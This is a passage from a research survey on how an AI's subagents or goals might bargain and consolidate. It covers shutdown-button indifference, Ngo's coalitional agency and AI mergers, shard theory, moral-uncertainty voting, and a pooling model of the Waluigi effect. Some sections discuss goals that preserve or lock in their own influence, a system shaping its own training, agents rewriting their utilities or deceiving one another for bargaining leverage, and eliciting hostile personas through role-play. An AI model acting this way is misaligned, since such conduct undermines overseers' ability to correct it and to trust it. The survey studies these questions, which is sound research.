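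Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions on how the agent chooses under uncertainty. Roughly, one is that the agent doesn't mind how probability is divided between earlier and later shutdown, so it has no reason to interfere with the button. Petersen hadn't yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it met those conditions and also followed Dynamic Strong Maximality. Petersen also agreed that collusion between subagents looked like the first major obstacle to building such an agent from them. In 2023, Thornley was still trying to work out whether ordinary training would tend to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences anyway.

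## 2022 to 2026: One utility function or a lasting coalition

Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract leaves open whether the committee will satisfy the independence axiom, which it must do to maximise expected utility. In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, who developed the theory of geometric rationality, argued that a group that wants to be fair to its members has good reason to reject the axiom. If he is right, subagents could reach a lasting agreement without merging into one utility maximiser.

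### Atlanta, Boston or California

Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would move to Boston. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like moving there far more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already gains so much in the more likely case.

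Garrabrant gives no utilities for the cities, but the story works if California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and the other utilities are as follows.

| | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

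A geometrically rational group ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of its members' expected utilities. For two equally powerful members, this gives the same ranking as Nash's product with a fallback of zero. When California isn't possible, choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's utility by 50% and halves Bob's. When California has an 80% chance, the same change raises Alice's expected utility by 10% and lowers Bob's by about 2%. With these numbers, Atlanta is the better second choice whenever the chance of California is above one in nine but short of certain.

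This violates the independence axiom, which says the 80% chance of California should make no difference because both plans contain it. Fixed weights would satisfy the axiom. Choosing Atlanta over Boston gives Alice one unit and takes one from Bob, so the choice would depend only on whose weight was larger.

The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple. They could have had the Boston plan for free, but they choose the Atlanta plan. After the job falls through, someone offers to let them move to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities from scratch, they will pay and end up in Boston with a penny less than if they had chosen the Boston plan at the start.

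Garrabrant replies that they would turn the offer down. Atlanta was Alice's part of a deal that also gave Bob a good chance of California, and they would keep to it. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the plan that looked best before it learned which possibility was real. Garrabrant then supposes that the couple never discussed Atlanta and Boston because they already had the California offer, which was later withdrawn. They might still choose Atlanta, since that is what they would have agreed to. An observer would have to know about a deal they never made to predict their choice.

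*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post that defends Garrabrant's position, relates it to Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that independence follows from two requirements: an agent carries out its plans, and each of its choices depends only on what is still possible. Garrabrant's couple meets the first requirement but not the second. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice and defended it in a 1990 book. A couple who knew they would give in later might have to pay for a non-refundable lease in Atlanta to stop themselves. A resolute couple wouldn't need the lease. Thornley objected in the comments that the post doesn't address the arguments against resolute choice.

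One can also defend independence by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Atlanta after narrowly missing California" and "Atlanta when California was never possible" could count as different outcomes, which the couple could value differently without violating the axiom. The post objects that no behaviour could violate an axiom defended this way. This defence would also make a utility function less useful for prediction, because an observer would have to learn a separate utility for each way of arriving in Atlanta.

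Garrabrant's reply depends on Bob keeping his word. Once the job falls through, Bob would get 2 in Boston and 1 in Atlanta, so he has the same reason to reopen the bargain as the loser of the cake bet. If the couple reopened it, they would choose Boston under Nash's rule.

### Saving the world or playing video games

Garrabrant also worked through a bargain within one person who wants both to save the world and to play video games. Saving the world has two-thirds of the bargaining power and playing has one-third. If the goals bargain only over the person's time, Nash's rule gives each goal a share of it equal to its share of the power.

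But the person may have more influence in some circumstances than in others. Suppose there are five equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of work does as much good as the world's number. If pᵢ is the share of time spent working in world i, the bargain maximises

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3).

The best plan is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in the other three. This serves both goals better than working two-thirds of the time in every world.

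Garrabrant thinks this plan is unfair to the game-playing subagent. Someone who wants to save the world may care equally about every world it could be, but someone who wants to play a game wants to play it in the world they are actually in. If they are in world 5, they get no benefit from the games they would have played in world 1. Garrabrant therefore replaces the game-playing subagent with five, one for each world, and gives each a fifteenth of the total power.

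| Arrangement | Share of time spent working in worlds 1 to 5 | Total good done | Total time playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same share | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 10 | 1.67 |
| One game-playing subagent | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Five game-playing subagents | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 |

The last row follows from the fact that a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. The bargain in effect picks the plan that maximizes the product of 15 numbers. Ten of them equal the total good done, and the other five equal the playing time in each world. Multiplying the playing time in world i by 10i doesn't change which plan is best, and it makes the 15 numbers add up to 150 whatever the person does. The product is therefore largest when each number is 10, which gives pᵢ = (i − 1)/i.

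A person who finds themselves in world 5 should act differently under the two versions of the bargain. With one game-playing subagent they should never play, and with five they should play a fifth of the time. The total power behind playing is the same in both cases, so the difference depends only on whether a game-playing subagent cares about worlds that turn out not to be real. Two observers could easily disagree about whether it does, since a person only ever acts in one world.

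Fixed weights can reproduce the plan for one game-playing subagent if an hour of play is worth more than the work in world 2 and less than the work in world 3. But they can't explain why the person in the last row would insist on dividing their time, because in each world a weighted sum is highest when all the time goes to one goal, unless the two goals are exactly tied.

### Why a fair coin doesn't fit one utility function

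Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same conflict. Suppose an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both require a coin toss. An arbitrator who maximised expected utility would value the toss at the average of the two possible results. Because that average can't be higher than the better result, the arbitrator could be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing directly, but could not prefer the coin.

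Peitler and Schlag use this case to prove that neither rule can come from maximising expected utility. Their proof applies to any rule that picks from the Pareto frontier and gives equal utility to parties in symmetric positions. If the coin toss is better than giving the item to person 1, independence implies that giving it to person 2 is better than giving it to person 1. But the same reasoning also implies that giving it to person 1 is better than giving it to person 2, which is a contradiction.

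Garrabrant concludes from such cases that independence is too strict. Peitler keeps independence and suggests other reasons the coin seems fair. People may care about having had a chance, in which case a public coin toss is a different outcome from an award with no toss. The coin may also break a tie, or stop a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. To exclude these reasons, Peitler suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. Peitler also points out that fairness needn't mean equal results, since the American Arbitration Association says its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in more than 94.5% of cases.

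Subagents are closer to the secret-coin case. A subagent that wants only to finish jobs gets nothing from having nearly won, so a lottery has no value for it beyond the outcomes. But this doesn't answer Garrabrant's argument that subagents want the lottery because each would otherwise risk agreeing to a rule that gives it nothing.

Peitler turns the secret coin into an axiom called "no benefit of randomization". If a bargaining rule picks an outcome when lotteries aren't available, that outcome must remain one of its choices when they are. This axiom leads to the scaled sum, with each party's fallback scored as 0, when combined with several standard conditions and a requirement that any mixture of two chosen outcomes is also acceptable.

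Peitler and Schlag's more general theory explains why the scales have to depend on something besides the two options being compared. They show that if a rule's group rankings satisfy the expected-utility axioms, respect unanimous preferences and treat everyone alike, those rankings must depend on preferences about unavailable options or sometimes change when an option is removed.

Their example, from the economist David Pearce, is a choice between two plans for five children. Four of them would get 1,001 toys under plan X and 1,000 under plan Y. The fifth has a fatal illness that only plan Y would cure. Considering only X and Y, four children prefer X and one prefers Y. To see how little the extra toy matters, one has to compare it with an option that isn't available, such as a plan under which one of the other four would die.

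Scaling scores using only the available options has its own drawback, as the data-centre scheduler shows. When all its plans are available, the balanced plan has a scaled sum of 1.3 and the fast plan has 1. When only those two plans are available, each subagent scores its preferred plan 1 and the other 0, so the plans tie. No single ranking can produce both results.

### One bargain, or a new one for every menu

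Whether bargaining produces a single utility function therefore depends on whether the rule satisfies independence when it compares options on a given menu and, separately, on whether it keeps the same ranking when the menu changes.

| Rule | Satisfies independence | Same ranking for every menu |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's product, with a constant fallback | No | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | No |
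| Sum rescaled to each menu | Yes | No |
| Sum with scales and weights fixed in advance | Yes | Yes |

Nash's rule keeps one ranking because it always prefers a larger product of gains. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) notes that a version of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives is closely related to whether a single ordering can explain a rule's choices. But the coin toss shows that the ordering behind Nash's rule isn't an expected-utility ranking. Peitler's scaled sum has the opposite limitation. Peitler requires the choice in each bargain to maximise some expected utility, but allows the utility function to differ between bargains.

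Only the last row describes a system with one utility function, and a single bargain can produce such a system. Suppose A and B divide an hour of computing time every day. On half the days, their utilities are the same as before. The rest are busy days, when B's work is worth twice as much to B. If they hold a new Nash bargain each day, A always gets 20 minutes, because doubling B's utilities doesn't change the split under Nash's rule. They can instead bargain once, work out which weights match the result, and use those weights from then on.

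| Arrangement | Weight on A | A's minutes on ordinary days | A's minutes on busy days | A's average utility | B's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bargain every day | Changes | 20 | 20 | 0.577 | 1.000 |
| Weights fixed on an ordinary day | 0.536 | 20 | 5 | 0.433 | 1.250 |
| Weights fixed on a busy day | 0.698 | 60 | 20 | 0.789 | 0.667 |
| One bargain covering both kinds of day | 0.620 | 40 | 10 | 0.612 | 1.000 |

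Daily bargaining misses a trade in which B gets more of the time on busy days, when it needs it more, and A gets more on ordinary days. Permanent weights of 0.61 on A and 0.39 on B would give A an average of 0.587 and B an average of 1.04, both more than they get from daily bargaining. Settling two decisions together gave Jenny's moral theories the same advantage.

The table also shows that the outcome depends heavily on when the subagents fix the weights. If they do it on the first day, without considering later days, A's share of an ordinary day is either 20 minutes or the whole hour, depending on what kind of day the first one is. In both cases the system maximises one utility function from then on.

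Garrabrant's couple fits this account too. Once they adopt their plan, an observer can reproduce every choice in it with fixed weights, as long as Alice's weight is between one and nine times Bob's. If California had never been possible, the observer would need to give Bob the larger weight to explain the move to Boston. In each history the couple looks like a single utility maximiser, and the violation of independence appears only when one compares the two histories.

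The account doesn't cover bargaining over an indivisible item, where no weighting of the subagents' utilities makes a coin toss better than both giving the item to one subagent and giving it to the other. The subagents could toss a coin once and let the winner's utility function govern the system permanently, which would consolidate it around one of two quite different goals. If they instead tossed a coin each time such an item came up, they would remain a coalition.

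### Subagents that lock in their influence

In *Coalitional agency* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered how such a coalition might develop as an AI becomes more intelligent. He had previously argued that an AI's goals would become increasingly systematic until it pursued a single simple goal. One obstacle is that the AI may want to protect its existing goals, though it can't keep them exactly as they are because its concepts change. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven. If the believer comes to think that souls and heaven don't exist, they have to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive.

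To model how an AI balances protecting its goals against making them more systematic, Ngo treats the goals as subagents that understand their situation and act in their own interests, including by trying to preserve themselves. He assumes that the AI also has a higher-level goal of systematising the others, and that the goals change as this one bargains with the rest. In his model, outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements, but they don't dominate the AI's behaviour.

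On these assumptions, the goals an AI ends up with depend heavily on the goals it started with. An unsophisticated early subagent might keep a lot of influence even after other subagents become far more intelligent, because it locked in that influence beforehand. Ngo compares this to how his childhood goals still influence him. By contrast, he expects that fully systematic AIs would converge on goals that seem similar from a human perspective. He treats that outcome as the extreme case in which the systematising goal has unlimited bargaining power.

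This claim is about minds in general and has no formal model, and Ngo calls it speculative and vague. The results on staged bargaining support part of it, since an early deal over minor options changed how A and B later divided the hour. But in that example both subagents accepted the early deal as binding until they agreed on something better.

Ngo recognises that this is a problem for his view. With nobody to enforce an agreement, a later and wiser version of the agent might break a promise that had turned out to be against its interests, and the earlier version might not be sophisticated enough to predict whether it would. He suggests that the later version could reason by symmetry that if it breaks its past self's promises, it can't expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. He thinks many agents might settle on keeping their commitments for this reason, but he presents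 this as an idea to investigate.

Another objection is that training rather than bargaining determines how a neural network's goals change, although Ngo thinks a system might eventually find ways to influence its own training. He also admits that it is more speculative to say that subagents understand their situation than to say that whole AIs do. He finds it plausible for a subagent as broad as a worldview, but much less plausible for smaller parts.

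Outside oversight could also shift the bargain. A subagent that shared human goals might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never did. The possibility of a warning would worsen the other subagents' fallback, just as A's ability to corrupt B's saved work worsened B's fallback in the example of threats.

### Whether two agents should merge

In 2025, Ngo returned to the idea and asked what a group of utility maximisers would become if they joined together. The standard answer, from Harsanyi's theorem, is another utility maximiser whose goal is a weighted sum of theirs. Ngo objected with a case in which Alice's and Bob's utilities each rise in proportion to how much cake they get. As when A and B divided the hour along a straight frontier, a weighted sum would either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent about who gets it. In the second case,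 the slightest incentive could make it give everything to one of them.

Ngo proposed that subagents agree on a procedure for making decisions instead of a utility function. Under the rule "I cut, you choose", each person does best by following the procedure honestly, and neither has to trust the other. Subagents might similarly divide decisions by type, vote, or take turns at random. Ngo expects bargaining over a procedure to be easier than bargaining over what to do in each case, since subagents can't foresee every situation. He suggested using prediction markets to combine their beliefs, auctions to choose actions, and, for values, a vote decided by one randomly drawn ballot.

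Several readers defended merging. One argued that two AIs should want a merger on the Pareto frontier, because otherwise another merger would be better for both. Only mergers that produce a utility maximiser reach the frontier. Where the frontier curves, the agents can pick one weighted sum of their utilities, and where it is straight, they can toss a coin to decide which utility maximiser to become. The reader expected curved frontiers to be more common among agents with realistic preferences, but accepted that bargaining would still determine which point on the frontier they chose. The argument therefore supports a single goal but doesn't establish which one.

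Another reader thought Ngo had misjudged the cake example. If Alice's utility rises in proportion to her cake, she should accept a 50% chance of no cake in exchange for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much. Suppose that half the time the available ingredients will make ten cakes to Alice's taste or eight to Bob's, and the other half the reverse. Alice and Bob each average 4.5 cakes if they always split the ingredients equally, but five if a merged agent that weights them equally gives all the ingredients to whoever would get more cakes from them.

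Ngo agreed with the calculation but doubted that such a deal would hold up under less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob would have reasons to mislead each other about costs. If Bob learned that he would never be the cheaper one to supply, he would want to leave. An ally of Alice's could also divert Bob's share of the resources to her by offering the pair cheap pies on the condition that Alice ate them.

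He made the same point about a marriage. One spouse could act as a dictator who gives full consideration to the other's wishes, which would keep their decisions consistent. But the other spouse would be foolish to agree, because nothing would make the dictator keep considering those wishes. Couples therefore accept some inefficiency so that each spouse keeps some power. In Ngo's view, agents can merge only in ways they can achieve starting from what they already are, and these may not reach the frontier.

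One proposed solution was secure joint construction, an idea credited to Tim Freeman. Agent A shows agent B what program it runs by agreeing to be replaced. Both agents supervise the construction of a new agent that runs the program, and A then hands over its resources and shuts down. Ngo thought this could work if the program contained an explicit utility function, which the agents could combine with another. If the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret, watching someone copy it doesn't reveal the preferences it encodes.

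Even an explicit utility function might not be the original one. Ngo imagined an agent that demands more cake because it will be very angry without it, and then rewrites itself so that this becomes true. In the example of the hour of computing time, if A changed itself to value every minute equally, Nash's rule would give it 30 minutes instead of 20. Measured by A's original utility function, its utility would rise from 0.577 to 0.707.

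The reader who had proposed secure joint construction replied that the agents could base the merger on each other's original goals, which they might infer from their training records. A superintelligent AI might be able to guess another's goals quite well. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent opponent would put as much effort into deception as the first AI put into detecting it. The reader then suggested that AIs might learn to open their internal workings to inspection if the other side did the same.

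Peitler deals with exaggeration differently, using a game in which each player proposes a plan and scores its value to each player from 0 to 1. If the players disagree, the proposal with the highest total score goes to each of them in turn. A player can accept the plan or take a payoff equal to their score. Anyone whose score is too high will take the payoff, which blocks the plan and leaves the other players with the fallback, so nobody gains by inflating the scores. But the players have to know one another's utilities, and something outside the bargain has to guarantee the payoffs.

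These obstacles may be smaller for subagents of one system than for two separate AIs, because subagents that share a memory might have less private information and can't leave the system. But they have no jointly monitored factory in which to build a replacement.

Another critic suggested that a coalition might collapse more simply, by choosing one subagent at random to lead it. Ngo answered that this is very far from the Pareto frontier. That is true in the hour example, where both subagents did better by bargaining than by drawing lots, but not when the frontier is a straight line, as in the cake example, where drawing lots loses nothing on average. Ngo also conceded that coalitions and ideal utility maximisers might behave alike at the limit of intelligence, but he placed that limit well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

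### Learned values that negotiate

Ngo's subagents are abstract, but shard theory suggests how something similar could form during training. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the original proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They describe a person's values as "shards", influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in certain contexts. For example, if someone's joke makes a friend smile, the pleasure strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time, this can build a friendship shard that affects the person's choices in similar situations.

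Udell and Noosphere89, two contributors to an online guide to the theory, extend this description to artificial neural networks. When a shard's influence leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, making the shard more likely to activate on similar input. If so, the order of training could matter, because a shard that formed early would influence the behaviour that later training rewarded.

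The bargaining claim is more ambitious. According to the guide *Shard Theory*, large networks may contain shards intelligent enough that it is useful to model them as negotiating with each other. The guide suggests that these negotiations might explain why people act against their own better judgement and why moral reflection changes their values.

Shards are active only in some contexts, so bargaining among them differs from the bargains economists study, in which every party is present. Suppose a network has one shard that responds to requests from users and another that responds to signs of danger. If only the first is active when the network forms a plan, the second can't affect the plan until something dangerous comes up. The compromise could then depend on which inputs activate both shards.

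One writer, asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like a utility maximiser, replied that a wide range of them would, but considered this a fairly mild claim. The writer saw a utility function as a yardstick that an agent constructs for its own decisions. Critics have described shard theory as little more than the common assumption that neural networks are collections of heuristics. A defender answered that the theory is about how interlocking heuristics gradually build up into intelligence, which a collection of shallow statistical rules would not do.

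To bargain as Ngo's subagents do, shards would need more than separate triggers and a history of reward. Each would have to be able to predict what the others would probably do and change its own influence in response. The overview *Shard Theory* argues that researchers can already test some of the theory's predictions on reinforcement-learning agents and, with less confidence, on language models.

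## 2021 to 2026: Evidence from trained systems

Researchers can build subagents into a learning system and watch how they settle conflicts, but these experiments can't show that ordinary training produces internal bargaining. Evidence about ordinary training has to come from mathematical models of neural networks and from tests of what language models choose.

### Moral theories that vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained an agent by trial and error to act on two moral theories. The agent moves around a small grid while a runaway trolley heads for X people, and it can reach a switch that diverts the trolley towards one bystander. A utilitarian subagent counts everyone harmed, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −X. A deontological subagent counts only the harm that the agent itself causes, so it scores diverting at −1 and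 doing nothing at 0.

Adding the theories' scores, weighted by credence, would require a common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for methods in which a theory's influence depends on the designer's credence in it and not on the units of its scores.

They called one method Nash voting, after Nash's work on equilibrium rather than his bargaining solution. Each subagent starts an episode with the same budget of votes. At every step it can vote for or against each action, with any strength its budget allows. The system multiplies the votes by the credences, takes the action with the highest total, and deducts the votes each subagent used from its budget. Each subagent is a small neural network that learns to vote by playing against the other. Training is meant to reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own votes.

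This method has no disagreement point, because some action always wins the vote. A subagent with enough credence never needs the other's consent. In the basic trolley problem, for example, both subagents put all their votes on their favourite action, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track.

When the agent had one budget of votes for two trolley problems, the stakes affected how its subagents voted. If few people were at risk in the first problem, a subagent could save votes for the second, where more people might be at risk. Jenny's moral theories also did better when they could give up one decision to win another.

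What is missing becomes clearer when the agent has three options: push a man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert it towards two bystanders, or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian's score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontologist's score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose to divert, even though diverting is the natural compromise when X is large. The subagent with more credence got its favourite option instead. Compromises appeared occasionally after Ecoffet and Lehman varied the opponent's goals during training, which made it harder for each network to tailor its votes to one opponent.

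Their other method, variance voting, stops subagents from exaggerating. The vote of subagent i for action a is

Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − mean of Qᵢ) / σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the credence and Qᵢ(a) is the total score that the subagent expects if the agent takes action a and then continues as usual. The mean is taken over the available actions. The number σᵢ measures how widely the subagent's scores typically vary between actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from Nash voting by making subagents vote in proportion to their real preferences and charging them for the square of each vote. Spending the whole budget then produces exactly this scale, if the sequence of situations is fixed.

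One can work out the effect by hand for a simplified trolley problem with a single decision, where X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. The spread σ is 2.60 for the utilitarian and 0.5 for the deontologist. The agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37% with 10 people on the track, or above 84% with two. In the three-option problem, simplified the same way and with five people at risk, the agent takes the compromise when its credence in utilitarianism is between 31% and 80%.

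Under variance voting, once the spreads settle, the agent maximises a weighted sum with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ. Ecoffet and Lehman note that training it is then equivalent to training a single learner on one combined reward. The agent's goals consolidate into one, but a formula sets their weights without any negotiation.

The weights still depend on the agent's other options. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that harms a great many people, which the utilitarian scores at −300 and the deontologist at −10. Neither would choose it, but it widens the spread of the utilitarian's scores far more, which reduces the utilitarian's votes on every other option. In the single-decision version, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from 10 people rises from 37% to 78%. Their trained agent also often did nothing where it had previously diverted the trolley, although it never chose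 doomsday. Nash voting gave the same results with or without the extra option.

### What goes wrong when subagents vote

The experiments also revealed a mistake that subagents can make when they decide one step at a time. In one version, a guard protects the man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. The utilitarian doesn't mind the lie, while the deontologist dislikes it, though much less than pushing. Q-learning, a standard training method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best possible action will follow. The utilitarian therefore voted heavily for the lie, expecting the push to follow, and then often lost the vote on pushing. When that happened, the agent had lied without pushing the man, which was worse for the deontologist than doing nothing and no better for the utilitarian.

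Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by having each subagent learn from the action the whole agent takes next. A subagent that bargains in stages similarly has to predict the later compromise, not just what it would do if it were in charge.

Ecoffet and Lehman also had to keep the outcome of a vote from depending on how the designer divides theories into subagents. Suppose deontology has 40% of the credence and utilitarianism 60%, each theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote is the square root of what the theory spends. If each theory spends its whole budget, utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the designer then splits deontology into two versions with 20% each, their combined vote is 0.89 and deontology wins. To avoid this, they gave every theory the same budget and multiplied its votes by its credence.

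They rejected drawing lots for a different reason. Suppose a theory with 0.1% of the credence recommends shutting down the internet forever. If the agent picks a theory at random for every decision and would carry out the shutdown whenever it picked that one, the chance of a shutdown passes 50% after about 700 decisions. Drawing lots only once would avoid the repeated risk, but many teams might deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and updating the credences would require another draw.

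A subagent might also steer the agent into situations where its rival has a lot at stake, so that the rival uses up its budget. Ecoffet and Lehman raised this possible problem, which is closer to Nash's threats, but did not investigate it.

Their networks were tiny, with two hidden layers, and they trained each variant once, for 10 million steps. Nash voting often failed to reach a stable equilibrium. They also supplied the subagents' goals and credences themselves, a limitation shared with Desai and colleagues' 2018 frozen-lake experiments.

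### A bargain at every training step

Bargaining can also take place during training. Aviv Navon and colleagues proposed this in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022), using Nash's bargaining solution.

When a network learns several tasks, each task has a gradient, which gives the small change to the network's parameters that would improve that task fastest. Programmers usually add the gradients. Navon and colleagues instead treat the tasks as parties bargaining over the next change. If they fail to agree, the network stays as it is, so the disagreement point is zero improvement for every task. The method picks the change of a given size that maximises the product of the improvements.

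Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients are (10, 0) for task A and (0, 1) for task B. Adding the gradients gives a change that almost entirely favours A. A gets 99.5% of the improvement it could have had from a change of that size, and B gets 10%. Under Nash's rule, both parameters change equally, and each task gets 71% of its maximum. Multiplying one task's scores by a constant does not affect the direction of the change under this rule.

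Each change becomes the fallback for the next bargain, so the result can depend on where training starts. Suppose two tasks have ideal parameter settings 10 units apart, and each task's loss is the square of the network's distance from its ideal. Nash's rule moves the network in the direction halfway between the directions to the two ideals. With very small steps, the network approaches both ideals at the same rate, so the difference between the two distances stays constant. Training stops on the line between the ideals, where any further movement would increase the loss on one of the tasks.

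| Starting distances from A's and B's ideals | Final distances under Nash's rule | Final distances when losses are added |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| 6 and 8 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 |

Both rows use the same tasks and differ only in the starting point. The network keeps its initial bias towards one task under Nash's rule, but not when the losses are summed.

The contrast is less clear in a large network, where many different settings may do equally well and even ordinary training can reach different ones. A difference in two networks' final behaviour therefore wouldn't prove that any bargaining had occurred. In addition, the training algorithm carries out the bargain here. The tasks have no information about each other, and no part of the finished network has to keep negotiating.

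### Networks as pools of smaller agents

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) presents a more general model, which applies to networks that nobody designed to bargain. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which for a language model could be the possible next words. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose the logarithm because developers train language models to give high log probability to the text in their training data. Ngo also proposed that an AI's goals might form a coalition.

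Several such agents combine by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their probabilities together, using their weights as exponents:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ / Z.

The weights β₁ and β₂ sum to one, and dividing by Z makes the pooled probabilities sum to one too. This pooling is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the members' log probabilities. It also gives each member a veto, because any outcome to which one member assigns zero probability has zero probability in the pool.

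The bargaining model fits the last step of most neural networks. A language model usually gives each possible word a score and then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If the scores are sums of contributions from several parts of the network, the output is a logarithmic pool.

Lee and colleagues say that a member benefits if its expected utility is higher when the pool's probabilities determine the outcome than when its own do. With only two outcomes, the members can never all benefit. If member i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the member's gain is

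(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

A member gains only if the pool gives the outcome that member already favours a higher probability than the member does. The pool's probability always lies between its members' probabilities. If two members give the first outcome 90% and 60%, an equally weighted pool gives it about 79%, so the less confident member gains 0.075 and the other loses 0.250. If they favour different outcomes, giving the first 90% and 20%, the pool gives it 60% and both lose.

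A third outcome makes a shared gain possible, because two members can agree on the likeliest outcome and disagree about the rest.

| Probabilities used | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Member 1's expected utility | Member 2's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1's | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | −0.386 | −0.420 |
| Member 2's | 0.900 | 0.030 | 0.070 | −0.420 | −0.386 |
| Equal logarithmic pool | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 | −0.381 | −0.381 |
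| Ordinary average | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.403 | −0.403 |

Multiplying the probabilities penalises outcomes on which the members disagree, so some probability moves from outcomes 2 and 3 to outcome 1, which both members favour. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.386 to −0.381. Ordinary averaging leaves both members worse off. Lee and colleagues compare it to choosing a random dictator and prove that it can never make one member better off without making another worse off.

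The shared gain is less like a gain from trade than it looks. Both members favour the same outcome, and either could raise its expected utility by putting more probability on it. If member 1 always chose outcome 1, it would get −0.105, far more than the pool gives it. Lee and colleagues use this effect in one of their proofs, where an agent benefits from pooling with a more extreme version of itself. The pool in the table is better for a member only if that member would otherwise keep drawing outcomes from its original probabilities.

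### Who sets the weights, and who the members are

The model takes the weights as given. In the example, both members gain only if member 1's weight is between about 37% and 63%. Within that range, raising that weight helps member 1 and hurts member 2, so they face an ordinary bargaining problem. A bargaining rule that used each member's own distribution as the fallback could solve it, but Lee and colleagues don't include one. Their results identify some groups that could benefit from joining together and others that couldn't under any weights.

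They also prove that any distribution without zeros can be split into any number of different members. Suppose a language model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. This could be an equal pool of two members that disagree about which answer is best, one giving them 77%, 18% and 5% and the other 20%, 30% and 50%. It could also be an equal pool of one member that prefers the first answer, giving them 66%, 24% and 11%, and another that has no preference and gives all three the same probability.

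Someone who sees only the probabilities can't tell which pair produced them, just as an economist who assumes enough selves within a person can explain almost any pattern of choice. Requiring every member to benefit rules out some decompositions but still leaves more than one. Lee and colleagues show that when a distribution has a decomposition that meets this requirement, so does every distribution close enough to it.

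Lee and colleagues show that a member can gain from joining a pool while one of its own subagents loses. If subagents could block changes, a merger that looked good for every member might still fail.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the Waluigi effect, a pattern reported in language models and named after Luigi's video-game rival. Once a model has been trained to be helpful, users can find it easier to get hostile behaviour out of it, often through role-play. In the paper, "Luigi" is a helpful member of the pool and "Waluigi" is a member with opposing preferences.

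If a developer increases Luigi's weight but wants the model's overall behaviour to stay almost the same, something has to cancel most of Luigi's extra influence. In the theorem, the change in the pool's log probabilities has size at most ε. For example, if Luigi and Waluigi have exactly opposite profiles of length 1 and ε is 0.04, raising Luigi's weight by 0.1 requires raising Waluigi's by at least about 0.06. This assumes that only those two changes affect how helpful the model is.

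The result depends heavily on that assumption. The weights must add up to one, so if Luigi and Waluigi both gain, another member has to lose. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that Waluigi is Luigi's only opponent and that no other member loses weight, but the second condition can't hold if both of them gain. The conclusion still holds if the member that loses weight is neutral between them. But a developer could instead take the weight from a second helpful member, and the model's behaviour would stay much the same without any increase in Waluigi. The more general inequality in the paper allows for this.

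Lee and colleagues also argue that developers could reduce bad behaviour further by bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by strengthening Luigi alone. How much they can reduce it depends on which adjustments to the model are available. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a bad outcome, and the available adjustments can cut it to 3.8% within the limit on overall change. If bringing out Waluigi makes a new type of adjustment possible, the same limit might allow a cut to 3.0%.

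The result follows because a developer with more adjustments to choose from can't do worse, and will do better if the new one affects the bad outcome in a way the others don't. Any adjustment that does this would help, whether or not it came from a hostile persona. The comparison also leaves out any harm or change caused by bringing out the persona.

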